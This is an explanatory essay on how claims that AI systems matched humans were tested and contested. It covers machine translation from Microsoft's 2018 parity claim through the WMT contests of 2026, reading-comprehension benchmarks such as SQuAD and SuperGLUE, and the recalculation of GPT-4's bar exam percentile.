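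This defence justifies the method better than the sample size. The competition's organisers measure a test's size by its number of distinct sentences, and by that measure Microsoft's test was small, since a typical evaluation at the competition covered about 1,500. Accepted practice had also developed for ranking competing systems. A mistaken tie between two of a dozen systems does little harm to a ranking, but it would invalidate a parity claim.

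Microsoft's critics were themselves slow to notice the problem of weak tests. Two groups re-evaluated the system in 2018, and neither discussed whether its own test was large enough, although one rated only 55 documents. Both could do this because Microsoft had released the ratings, the machine's translations and the new human translation so that outsiders could check the claim. The count of 181 sentences came from the same release.

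## Who judges, and on what text: translation claims from 2018 to 2026

In 2018, two groups, led by Samuel Läubli at the University of Zurich and Antonio Toral at the University of Groningen, had people judge the output of Microsoft's best system, Combo-6, and the new human translation again under different conditions. Microsoft's crowd workers had rated single sentences in random order, and about half of the Chinese sentences were themselves translations from English. Both groups found the human translation better. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) combined the two studies and added new experiments.

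### Single sentences and whole articles

Läubli's group recruited professional translators through an online freelance marketplace. Each judge saw two unlabelled English versions side by side, one from Combo-6 and one from Microsoft's human translator, and picked the better one or declared a tie. Some judged accuracy, or how well the English conveyed the Chinese. Others judged fluency, or how well it read as English, without seeing the Chinese. Each judge rated 50 complete news articles and 104 single sentences. The researchers mixed in a few versions with scrambled words to catch judges who were not reading.

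| Question | Text shown | Machine better | Tie | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Accuracy | Whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency | Single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency | Whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

On single sentences, the judges of accuracy preferred the machine's version more often, but by a margin that chance easily explains, which agrees with Microsoft's result. On whole articles, they significantly preferred the human version. Excluding ties, the human version won 46% of the comparisons on sentences and 58% on articles. If the ratings were independent, chance would produce a shift that large only once or twice in a hundred experiments. The judges of fluency significantly preferred the human version on both sentences and articles.

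Judging isolated sentences favours the machine because it hides errors that human translators, who read the whole article, rarely make. In one article, the first two sentences both name a festival in Hong Kong. The human translator wrote "2016 Ullam Cultural Festival" both times. Combo-6 wrote "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" and then "2016 Python Cultural Festival". It translated each sentence separately, so it could not keep the name consistent. A judge who reads no Chinese and sees only the second sentence has no reason to suspect a mistake, but one who has just read the first sentence will notice it. In another article, Combo-6 wrote "his family" and then "their parents" when referring to the Olympic shooter Zhang Binbin, who is a woman.

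### Source text that was already a translation

Of the 2,001 Chinese sentences in Microsoft's test set, 1,001 came from Chinese-language newspapers. The other 1,000 came from English newspapers, and the organisers of the yearly contest had paid translators to put them into Chinese. For that half, Microsoft's system was translating English news back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler and more regular than original writing, a style called translationese. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, compared samples of about 22,270 words from each half and found that the original Chinese had 13% more variety in its vocabulary.

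They also had five judges rank three versions of each sentence: Microsoft's human translation, Combo-6 and Google's public service. The judges worked through 49 articles in their original order, with the neighbouring Chinese sentences in view, and made 6,675 pairwise comparisons. A statistical method turned these comparisons into a score for each version. On articles originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 and Combo-6 1.20, a significant difference. On articles originally written in English, Combo-6 scored 1.06 and the human translation 0.77, but the difference was not significant.

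Only eight of the 49 articles came from English, but Toral and colleagues found the same effect in Microsoft's own ratings. Microsoft's system scored more than 6 points higher out of 100 on translated text than on original text, and Google's scored more than 10 points higher, while the human translation's score hardly changed. On original Chinese, the human translation led by about 5 points, and the lead was significant when the researchers analysed those ratings separately. This is difficult for defenders of the 2018 claim to answer, because the ratings came from Microsoft's raters and procedure, and only the mix of texts was different.

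### Professional translators and other bilinguals

Two of the five judges were professional translators, and the other three were language-technology researchers, native speakers of Chinese with advanced English. The professionals ranked the human translation well ahead of Combo-6 (2.25 against 1.20), while the researchers ranked it only slightly ahead (1.32 against 0.94), and only the professionals' gap was significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more often. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.25 and the researchers 0.13. An earlier project covering 11 languages found that crowd workers, too, were more accepting of machine output than professionals.

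Läubli and colleagues conclude that the non-professionals saw parity where the professionals did not. That overstates the result, because the non-professionals, who were researchers, still ranked the human translation first. Two professionals are also a small sample, especially since they agreed so little. Expertise alone does not explain the gap, since the professional translators in Zurich saw no significant difference in accuracy when they judged isolated sentences.

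### The quality of the human translation

A parity claim also depends on which human translation the machine has to match. Läubli and colleagues ordered a second translation of the originally Chinese articles from another agency, with a final check by a native English speaker. Judges who read whole articles preferred this edited version to the machine's by 61% to 18% on fluency, but by only 50% to 41% on accuracy, which was not a significant difference. They also judged the human translation that Microsoft had bought more accurate than the edited version, by 64% to 27%. On accuracy, the two professional translations therefore differed from each other more than either differed from the machine's, although different judges made some of the comparisons. If Microsoft had bought the edited version instead, its critics could have tested accuracy on whole articles and found no significant difference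 between human and machine.

A bilingual co-author then marked the errors in 150 sentences from all three versions, reading them in context and without knowing which version was which. Each count is the number of sentences with at least one error of that kind.

| Sentences out of 150 with | Microsoft's human translation | Edited human translation | Combo-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 81 | 103 | 118 |
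| A wrong word | 51 | 52 | 85 |
| A missing word | 37 | 69 | 56 |
| A wrong name | 16 | 19 | 30 |
| Wrong word order | 1 | 4 | 17 |

The machine chose wrong words and scrambled word order more often than either human translator. The edited translation had the most omissions. Its editor had improved the English partly by cutting. For example, it left out the word "recently" from a report that executives of the Chinese company Suning had recently met Apple several times.

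More than half of the sentences in the better human translation contained an error. Microsoft's check of Combo-6 had found wrong words in 7.6% of sentences, while this one found them in 57%. The sentences were different, and the co-author was evidently much stricter, so an error rate on its own is weak evidence of a translation's quality. Comparing the three columns is more informative because one person marked them all blind.

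Läubli and colleagues recommend that evaluators hire professional translators as judges, show them whole documents, and ask about fluency as well as accuracy. They also advise against editing the human translation so heavily that it loses meaning, and recommend using only texts originally written in the language the system translates from. The evidence is limited, as the researchers acknowledge. It comes from four or five judges per experiment, a single annotator for the error counts, one direction of translation and one kind of text.

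### The contests of 2018 and 2019

Microsoft's test set came from the annual contest at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Companies and universities submit systems, the organisers buy human translations of the same texts, and people judge both. In 2018, an English-to-Czech system from Charles University in Prague scored significantly higher than the human translation. The organisers warned against treating this as proof of parity, because their procedure needed updating.

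The updated 2019 evaluation used only original source texts and showed judges the sentences of each article in order. The same Czech system scored significantly below the human translation. The gap on standardised scores was 11–22% when judges saw isolated sentences, 24% when they saw the sentences in context and 39% when they rated whole documents.

The 2019 contest still produced three new claims. Facebook's system was significantly better than the human translation from English to German and tied with it from English to Russian. Several systems tied with the human translation from German to English. Toral re-tested all three claims in 2020 on the first 20 articles of each test set, just over 300 sentences. Fourteen judges, eight of them translators, compared the versions directly and could consult the whole article.

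From English to Russian, the translators preferred the human version by 42% to 34% and the other judges by 46% to 36%. Both differences were significant, so the claim of parity failed. From English to German, the translators preferred the human version by 37% to 35%, so the machine was not superhuman, but the claim of parity held. It also passes a stricter test. Leaving out ties, the translators preferred the human version in 222 of 432 comparisons, and the 90% interval for that share is about 47% to 55%, well inside the 40% to 60% margin used earlier to illustrate an equivalence test.

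The German-to-English result depended on which human translation the machine was compared with. The contest's judges used one human translation as the standard and scored a second one, along with the machines' output, against it. The machine's wording was much closer to the standard than the second human translation's was. When Toral had two translators compare all three versions with the German, they clearly preferred the second human translation to both the standard and the machine's version, but had no significant preference between those two. The contest's judges had probably given the better human translation lower scores because its wording differed from the standard.

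Toral then asks who should judge parity. Most people who use machine translation are not translators. If they see no difference between human and machine output, that may be the parity that matters to them, even if a professional would disagree. The one non-translator who judged German to English preferred the machine to the better human version by 66% to 19%. Ordinary readers can judge reasonably well whether a translation is pleasant to read, but they usually cannot tell when it is wrong, often because they cannot read the original.

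### When the human reference stopped winning

For a few language pairs each year, the WMT organisers pay professionals to mark every error and grade its severity, and they calculate a score from the marks. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports how the human references, the translations that the organisers had bought, ranked in these pairs. In 2022 and 2023 a human reference came first in five of six pairs. In 2024 one came first in none of the three pairs. The reference was second of 15 entries from Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 from English to Spanish. The two references from English to German were sixth and ninth of 19.

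The 2025 contest was much larger. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports human evaluation of 16 language pairs, 15 of which had a human reference. The texts included news, social media, speech and fiction, all originally written in the source language. For some kinds of text, the organisers chose the passages that a program predicted would be hardest to translate. Judges saw whole passages in context, and for most pairs they marked errors and then scored each passage out of 100. The human reference was first or statistically tied for first in six of the 15 pairs, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in 14 of the 16.

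| From English to | Human reference: score | Human reference: rank | Best system: score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 1 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 1 | 85.8 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 1 | 78.8 |
| Ukrainian | 87.3 | 5–8 | 90.3 |
| Russian | 70.5 | 9–11 | 83.4 |
| Chinese | 82.1 | 11–13 | 88.4 |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 2 | 9.8 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because each language had different judges. In the Maasai row, Gemini ranked above the human reference, but that rank means little because the judges considered both translations almost worthless and their scores correlated only weakly with one another.

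The results also varied with who judged. The human reference was in the winning group for five of the six pairs judged by professional translators or linguists, but for only one of the nine judged by high-scoring crowd workers or a university's linguists, researchers and students. This fits the earlier finding that professionals notice more of the difference between human and machine translation. It is weak evidence, though, because the languages and the agencies that supplied the references also differed. For two of the nine pairs, English to Czech and Czech to German, a single person did all the judging.

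Poor reference translations account for some of the machines' success. Kocmi and colleagues note that several agencies supplied the references, which did not necessarily get the editing that a publisher or a court would require. The Russian reference was probably one of the poor ones. Two language models that scored the references rated it lowest, and the human judges also put it far behind the best system.

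In other cases, the machines themselves seem to have improved. In 2024, annotators found errors in only 19% of the passages in the Spanish reference, the lowest share in any of the closely annotated pairs, yet seven entries ranked above it. For Serbian, a researcher with translation experience re-checked nine of the 2025 entries on 40 documents after finding that the official judges had missed obvious mistakes and marked correct passages as wrong. Gemini still had fewer errors than the human reference and a higher overall score. The human reference had slightly more of what the researcher called "rewards", passages that depart from the English wording and read completely naturally. These made up about 4% of its words, against 3.5% of Gemini's.

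For many languages, then, the best systems by 2025 did at least as well as the translation an agency supplied on an ordinary order. Microsoft used a similar standard for transcription when it measured its regular vendor. The contests do not test machines against the best human translators, whereas IBM had tried to test its system against the best transcribers.

### The 2026 contest and its references

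By 2026 WMT's organisers had largely stopped treating a translation written from scratch as the standard. According to WMT (2026), the references are machine translations that people corrected or that software selected and reviewed. Judges now see several translations of a passage together instead of one at a time. *In the Blind* (2026), a paper on building references by machine, reports that the evaluation covered 48 systems and about 102,000 annotations. The paper's own machine-built references were one of the entries.

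*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) uses a language model to rank the contest's entries. Machine translations that people had corrected came first or second in every language pair where they appeared, with an average rank of 1.3. Human translations written from scratch had an average rank of 13.3, in the middle of the table. In Microsoft's 2018 evaluation, translations written from scratch ranked above corrected machine translations. Machine drafts have improved enormously since then, which is a good reason to expect a reversal. But an automatic judge may favour text that stays close to the structure of the original, as corrected machine output does, and according to the paper, only human judgements could distinguish between the two explanations.

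### Novels, and tests built from machine failures

Machine translation faces stronger human competition in literature. The 2025 contest gave its highest marks to translations of fiction, but its judges were marking errors, and a translation without errors can still lose the author's voice. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) instead asked 15 keen readers to judge translations from 15 recent, critically acclaimed novels in French, Polish and Japanese. The professional English translations were published in 2025 and 2026. For the machine versions, models from Anthropic and OpenAI drafted, reviewed and revised each other's work.

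Each reader read about 8,000 words of a novel in the human and machine versions, without knowing which was which, and said which they would rather continue. Two readers did this for each book, and they chose the human version in 19 of 30 cases (63%). After a day's break they compared the same text side by side in passages of about 300 words, and chose the human version in 522 of 772 comparisons (68%). Only the result for passages was statistically significant, probably because there were more comparisons, since the shares were similar. Readers described the human versions as "having soul" and one of the machine versions as "translation for dummies". The machine versions varied more in quality within a single book.

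The readers were willing to keep reading after 54% of the machine excerpts, against 66% of the human ones. When asked which version was the machine's, they were right in 17 cases out of 30, little better than guessing, and they tended to prefer whichever version they believed was human. They judged the English without checking it against the original, so the study doesn't measure how faithful the translations are. Every automatic scorer tested, including language models acting as judges, rated the machine versions higher, which is another reason for caution about the automatic ranking of the 2026 contest.

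Researchers have responded to saturation by making the tests harder. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report by the AI company Cohere on its translation model, calls an expanded version of the 2024 contest's test set mostly "solved" by the best systems and says the 2026 set is significantly harder. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) built the Last Translation Benchmark from 3,456 examples in 109 languages that contributors chose because machines get them wrong. A contributor submits a text, a correct translation and rules for checking the difficult part. The example qualifies only if at most two of about ten leading systems pass. One example is the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." In Czech, the usual word for a nurse is feminine, and all the systems shown used it, although the sentence makes clear that these nurses are men.

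The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed about 42% of the examples and Google Translate about 2%, while the contributors' own translations passed about 99%. These figures do not estimate the general gap between people and machines, because the benchmark includes only examples that machines fail and the contributor's translation passes. Zouhar and colleagues call it a stress test, not a measure of typical quality. When the researchers gave language models the checking rules along with the text, the models' average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%. The models could mostly write the correct translation but had failed to detect the problem.

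Human judges overlooked many of the same problems. Twenty-two bilingual people scored translations of 317 examples on a 100-point scale, first without the rules and then with them. After they read the rules, their score for the human translations rose from 81 to 91, and their score for Gemini's fell from 77 to 68.

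## What the test measures: reading comprehension

In January 2018 Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, announced that one of its programs had beaten people on a reading test by 82.44 to 82.304. Luo Si, the company's chief scientist for language processing, called this "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension" in *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, an article on Alizila, the company's news site. A Microsoft program scored 82.650 on the same test. Critics of the transcription and translation claims had mostly argued about who the humans were and how judges compared them with the machines. Critics of the reading claims asked whether a higher score on the test meant better reading at all. Psychologists call this a question of construct validity, or how well a test measures the ability people take it to measure.

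### How SQuAD works

The test was the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016, *SQuAD*) picked 536 articles at random from among the most prominent pages of English Wikipedia. They hired online pieceworkers to write up to five questions about each paragraph and highlight the answers in the text. The answer to each of the 107,785 questions is a span, an unbroken run of words from the passage. A program receives the passage and the question and has to return a span. For example, one passage explains that precipitation is water vapour that condenses and "falls under gravity", and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". The researchers kept a tenth of the articles secret, and teams had to send in their programs to get an official score.

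SQuAD has two scores, both of which ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the percentage of answers that are identical to one of the recorded human answers. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the program's words that appear in the recorded answer, and recall is the share of the recorded answer's words that the program returned. Suppose the recorded answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the program returns "monsoon trough". The program scores 0 for exact match. The scoring ignores "the", so the recorded answer has four words. Both of the program's words are among them, so precision is 2/2 and recall is 2/4, which gives an F1 of 0.67. If a question has several recorded answers, the highest F1 counts. The final score is the average over all questions.

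To estimate human performance, Rajpurkar and colleagues had at least two more workers answer every test question. They treated the second person's answer as the human prediction and the other people's answers as correct. The human score on exact match is therefore the share of questions on which one paid worker highlighted the same words as at least one of the others. People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, and in most of the mismatches one person had highlighted a few more words than another. On version 1.1 of the test, which the companies competed on, the figures are 82.304% and 91.221%.

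### The scores of January 2018

Stanford's public ranking gives both scores for both companies:

| | Date | Exact match (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 82.304 | 91.221 |
| Microsoft's r-net+ | 3 January 2018 | 82.650 | 88.493 |
| Alibaba's SLQA+ | 5 January 2018 | 82.440 | 88.607 |

The test has 9,533 questions. People scored an exact match on 7,846 of them, Alibaba's program on 7,859 and Microsoft's on 7,879. The programs therefore led by 13 and 33 questions, or about 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points. On a test of this size, chance is a plausible explanation for any gap smaller than about one percentage point, so the exact-match result was a statistical tie.

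People beat the programs on F1 by more than 2.6 points, a gap that chance doesn't explain. When their answers weren't exact matches, people still earned about half the available F1 credit, while the programs earned about a third. The programs more often highlighted the wrong part of the passage, whereas people more often highlighted the right part with an extra word. No program passed the human F1 score until late September 2018, when another Microsoft system reached 91.677%.

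Microsoft and Alibaba both claimed to be first. Microsoft later described its system as the first to achieve parity with people on SQuAD, but the World Economic Forum's *These robots beat humans in the Stanford reading test* (2018) says that Microsoft's result was finalised shortly after Alibaba's.

When headlines announced that computers could now read better than people, the test's creators and other researchers objected. Yoav Goldberg, who specialises in language processing at Bar-Ilan University, said that SQuAD "was not designed to be a realistic assessment" of reading comprehension as most people understand it. It was meant for comparing machine-learning methods, and the researchers had measured people's scores to check the quality of the questions, not to find out how well people read. Vincent (2018) also interviewed two of SQuAD's creators, Pranav Rajpurkar and Percy Liang, for *No,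 machines can't read better than humans*. Liang said that even primary-school reading exercises are harder, because they ask why a character did something or what would have happened otherwise. Rajpurkar defended the achievement, saying that before SQuAD nobody could be certain that computers would ever match people even on factual questions about Wikipedia.

The scores support the claim that machines read better than people only if nobody can answer the questions without reading the passage, a careful reader would score 82.304%, and a program that does well on these questions will do well on other texts.

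### Whether the questions require reading

There is some evidence that the questions require reading comprehension. Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 192 questions and found that all differed in wording or grammar from the sentence that contained the answer. About 14% required combining information from several sentences. A simple program that looked for the part of the passage sharing the most words with the question got only 12.5% of the test questions exactly right.

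The questions are easier than they look because the answer is always in the passage. A program only has to find the most likely phrase, without determining whether the passage answers the question. Liang's example was a question about when someone was born. A program can detect the word "when" and look for dates.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, had already tested how far programs relied on such cues, six months before the two companies' announcements. They added one misleading sentence to the end of each passage. It shared many words with the question but did not answer it. They made the sentences in four steps:

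1. A program changed the question's meaning by swapping some words for opposites or near neighbours. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. It chose a false answer of the same type as the true one, in this case "Central Park".
3. It combined the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
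4. Online workers corrected the grammar, and three others threw out any sentence that was ungrammatical or that contradicted the true answer.

Each question had up to five candidate sentences. In the harsher version of the experiment, the researchers tried all of them on each program and kept the one that lowered its score the most. In the milder version, they picked one at random. They tested 16 published programs on 1,000 questions.

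| | Original passages (F1) | One random misleading sentence (F1) | Most damaging sentence (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 programs, average | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People, majority of three | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

The middle column is the fairer comparison, because in the last one people get up to five chances to make a mistake and only the worst result counts. Their score there would fall somewhat even if the passages were unchanged. With one random sentence added, people lost 3.4 points and the programs lost almost 29. When the added text was instead ten words of gibberish, chosen to confuse each program, the average score for four programs fell to 6.7.

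One question was about a quarterback who was 38 when he played in Super Bowl XXXIII. A leading program correctly answered John Elway. After the researchers added a sentence to the passage saying that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV, the program answered Jeff Dean. A person reading both sentences would see that the new one was about a different player, number and game.

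The experiment did not include the two programs from January 2018, though Rajpurkar told Vincent that they too relied on matching patterns. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) reports that programs trained on similar examples were no longer easily fooled by this method. The training did not necessarily make them better readers, though.

### What a careful reader would score

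The workers who produced the human figure earned $9 an hour, and their recommended pace was five questions in two minutes, which works out to 24 seconds and 6 cents per question. Goldberg suggested that "maybe they weren't really doing their best".

The scoring method also put the human workers at a disadvantage. A program's answer could match any of the recorded answers, but the second worker's answer, which was used to calculate the human score, could match only the others. *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018), an article by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, gives an example. Asked about the home of the Scottish Parliament, one worker answered "Edinburgh" and two answered "Scottish Parliament building". "Edinburgh" is a sensible answer, but it lowered the human score. A program that gave the same answer would have got full marks, because it would have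 matched that worker's. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang concede that the original method probably underestimates people.

Other methods gave other figures. Jia and Liang's majority vote of three workers produced an F1 of 92.6%. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival test built on news articles, gives a human F1 of only 80.7% for SQuAD, measured by a different method. The date on which machines "passed people" depends on which of these is the human baseline:

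| Human baseline on SQuAD | Human score | First program above it |
|---|---|---|
| F1, *NewsQA*'s method | 80.7 | January 2017 |
| Exact match, official figure | 82.3 | January 2018 |
| F1, official figure | 91.2 | September 2018 |
| F1, majority of three workers | 92.6 | October 2018 |

The comparison is rough because the people and the programs did not always answer the same questions. Still, the dates span less than two years, so the disputed choice of baseline affects when the claim became true more than whether it did.

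### Whether the success carries over to other texts

The 2018 programs trained on about 87,600 SQuAD questions before taking the test, which used the same kind of questions. To find out how much their skill depended on this similarity, other researchers later wrote four new sets of questions in the same format. On a set that used fresh Wikipedia paragraphs, programs did about as well as on the original test, so they had not simply adapted to the old test questions. But their F1 scores fell by about 4 points on *New York Times* articles, 14 on Reddit posts and 17 on Amazon product reviews. People scored about the same on all four sets. A person who can read an encyclopedia can usually read a product review, and most people who heard that a machine reads better than humans would have assumed the same of the machine.

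Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang also tested whether a program notices that a text does not contain the answer, a skill the original questions left out. They paid workers to write 53,775 questions that looked answerable but were not, and mixed them with the old ones to make SQuAD 2.0. One passage mentions a 1937 treaty that prohibited the hunting of certain whales, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The passage doesn't answer the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", but a program that looks for a name near the date will find the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

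The best program the researchers tested had an F1 of 85.8% on the old test, 5.4 points behind people. When trained and tested on the new one, it scored 66.3% against 89.5% for people, a gap of 23.2 points. A program that declined to answer any question would have scored 48.9% on the new test. The human figure was also more reliable this time, because the researchers collected an average of 4.8 answers per question, allowed a minute for each, and took the majority answer.

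The gap closed within a year. In March 2019 a system built on BERT, a language model that Google had released the previous autumn, passed the human figures on both scores. By June 2021 the best system had reached 90.9% on exact match, against 86.8% for people. Unlike the systems of January 2018, these systems beat a majority vote of people, and did so on a test that penalized guessing.

### SuperGLUE and its baselines

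SuperGLUE covers a wider range of reading skills. Its tasks include deciding whether one sentence follows from another, working out what a pronoun refers to, and answering questions that depend on several sentences. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) created it because systems had passed the human score on its predecessor, GLUE, little more than a year after GLUE's release, scoring 88.4 against 87.1 for humans.

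For four of the tasks, Wang and colleagues took the human scores from earlier papers. For the others, they hired online workers, who first practised on 30 examples. Those who did at least as well as the median worker went on to the test. Five workers answered each of 100 randomly chosen questions per task, and the majority answer counted as the human answer. Averaged over the eight scored tasks, people scored 89.8 and the researchers' best system scored 71.5. Wang and colleagues expected the gaps to be hard to close. Systems from Google and Microsoft passed the human average in January 2021, and by 2023 the human average ranked eighth.

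The initial 18-point gap resulted partly from how the researchers chose the tasks. They received about 30 proposals and rejected those that were too easy for a BERT-based system or too hard for people without extensive training, which left tasks on which people did well and the machines of early 2019 did not. The gap was useful for measuring progress, but it did not show how far behind people those machines were at reading in general.

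Declerck and colleagues, whose 2023 review of these baselines was the source of the BoolQ example in the opening section, found that the best systems beat people on six of the ten tests, including two that did not count towards the average. They also found that the human score was not calculated the same way for every task. In most tasks it came from a group of people voting, but in a task about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it was the average of individuals working alone. If five people each get 85% of the answers right and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 97% of the time, so a system could beat every member of the group and still lose to their vote.

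Declerck and colleagues also found errors in the answer key. One passage calls shower gel "an effective and perfectly acceptable substitute to shampoo", but the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is yes. Another question is which factors cause changes in the motion of a moving object. "Mass of the object" counts as correct and "The object's mass" as wrong. A careful reader would treat these two answers alike and so lose a point on one of them. A system can score higher than that reader, without understanding the passage any better, if it has learned from thousands of training examples which answers the people who wrote the key tended to prefer.

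They concluded that nobody had good evidence that language models were superhuman readers, and that without a properly designed comparison, nobody could claim that people were still better either. This is a fair reading of the evidence. The flaws they found make the size and even the direction of the gap uncertain, but do not show that the true human score is higher than the machine's.

### Benchmarks as tools for comparing systems

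Researchers who build benchmarks have a good reply to much of this criticism, and Goldberg's remark contains most of that reply. A benchmark is meant to show whether one method works better than another. It can do this despite narrow questions, errors in the answer key and a rough human baseline, because every system gets the same questions and is scored with the same key. Researchers also replaced these benchmarks quickly. SQuAD 2.0 came out five months after the announcements of January 2018, and SuperGLUE came out as soon as GLUE had stopped being useful. On this view, passing the human score mainly meant that it was time for a new benchmark.

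This justifies the benchmarks but not the announcements of parity. A benchmark can rank two systems without an accurate human score, or without any human score, but a claim of parity depends entirely on the human score. Researchers who only want a ranking therefore have little reason to spend money on a careful human baseline, and a company that wants to announce parity then has to rely on a number that nobody produced for that purpose.

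The series of replacement tests is better evidence of progress than any single result. If systems had only learned the quirks of SQuAD, they should have stalled when researchers added unanswerable questions or moved to tasks that didn't involve highlighting a phrase. Each time, they fell far behind, then caught up within about a year or two. Some of that improvement came from training on the new questions, but much of it came from language models that had learned from huge amounts of ordinary text and could apply what they had learned to many tasks. The claim that machines had matched people at reading was wrong in January 2018, but it became more plausible with each replacement.

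### Reading tasks in 2025 and 2026

Paragraph-length questions like SQuAD's no longer separate the leading systems. The specialised programs at the top of its rankings date from 2021, and general models have since replaced them. When ChatGPT was new, it was about 20% worse than the best specialised systems on SQuAD 2.0, according to Declerck and colleagues. The format may explain some of that gap, because a chatbot that answers correctly in a full sentence fails an exact-match test. Models still sometimes miss what a short text implies, as they did in the 2026 translation examples with the nurses who hold a men's world record.

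The larger change is in the length of the texts. A SQuAD passage has a couple of hundred words. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, accepts about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, or roughly 700,000 English words, which is longer than *War and Peace*. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 47 hours to read that much text, which the model processes within minutes.

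This makes a human baseline much harder to obtain. Researchers could afford to have five people read a paragraph and vote on the answer, but few can afford to pay five people to read for a week before the first question. If they set a time limit instead, most people will skim or search, and their scores will mainly measure how much a person can find in that time. This is the right comparison for a lawyer who has an afternoon to look through a thousand pages of contracts, and who would find a model that beats people under that limit useful. But to find out whether a model understands a novel as well as someone who has read it, researchers would have to recruit people who had already finished the book.

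## What an exam score shows: pass marks, percentiles and comparison groups

Professional exams seem to offer good human baselines that are easy to obtain. Thousands of people take them every year after months of preparation, and they have a strong reason to try because their careers depend on the result. The public also knows what it means to pass. In 2018 the British company Babylon Health said its software could pass a test for family doctors. OpenAI made the best-known claim of this kind in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists GPT-4's results on more than 30 exams and contests, and places the model in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated version of the bar exam, which US law graduates take to become lawyers. The previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom 10%.

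### From right answers to a percentile

The Uniform Bar Exam, which most US states use, has two halves worth 200 points each. One is a six-hour test of 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other is six hours of writing, with six essays and two longer tasks based on supplied documents. Examiners convert the number of right answers in the multiple-choice half into a scaled score, so that candidates who get a harder set of questions are not penalised. GPT-4 got about 76% of the questions right, which is a scaled score of 158 according to a conversion chart. Examiners also adjust the written grades until they have roughly the same average and spread as the multiple-choice scores. The researchers who tested GPT-4 put its written half at 140, for a total of 298. Most states that use the exam pass anyone who scores at least 270.

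A candidate passes or fails regardless of how the others do. A percentile is the share of some group that scored lower, so it depends on the group as well as the score. Suppose 1,000 people take an exam with a pass mark of 270. Of these, 800 are taking it for the first time and 200 have failed it before.

| Score | First-time takers | Repeat takers | All takers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 270 (fail) | 240 | 140 | 380 |
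| 270 to 289 | 240 | 40 | 280 |
| 290 or more | 320 | 20 | 340 |

A machine then scores 290 on the same exam. It outscores 660 of the 1,000 takers, which puts it at the 66th percentile. It outscores 480 of the 800 first-time takers (the 60th percentile) and 280 of the 620 people who passed (the 45th). If the next sitting has 200 first-time takers and 800 repeat takers, and each group is as able as before, a score of 290 will be higher than 840 of the 1,000 scores, which will put it at the 84th percentile.

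### How GPT-4 reached the top tenth

Two legal scholars, Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, ran the simulated exam with the legal-technology company Casetext. Casetext had just launched an assistant for lawyers that ran on GPT-4, according to LawNext (2023), so it had a commercial interest in the score. Trained lawyers on the research team graded the essays against sample answers that Maryland had published as good ones. This grading was not blind, but the team later gave blinded samples to independent lawyers, whose grades were as high or higher.

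Real bar examiners work differently, as Martínez (2024) points out in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*. They are trained and follow a detailed marking guide for each question. Before they start, they all grade the same 30 essays and make sure their scores agree. Maryland describes its sample answers as neither average nor perfect, and it is unclear what grades they received. A grader who compares an answer with these samples can therefore tell that it resembles a good one, but not how many points it deserves.

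The evidence for the percentile was even weaker. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. According to a footnote in Katz and Bommarito's paper, GPT-4 would approach the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent sitting. Martínez found a chart that fits, from the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois, where a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In February 2021, for instance, Illinois had 426 repeat takers and 284 first-time takers. On the state's July chart, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

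### The recalculated percentiles

| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Nobody publishes the scores of first-time takers, so Martínez estimated them by assuming that they follow a bell curve. The average was known, at 287.6. The spread (the standard deviation) follows from the pass mark and the share of people who fail:

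spread = (pass mark − average) / z

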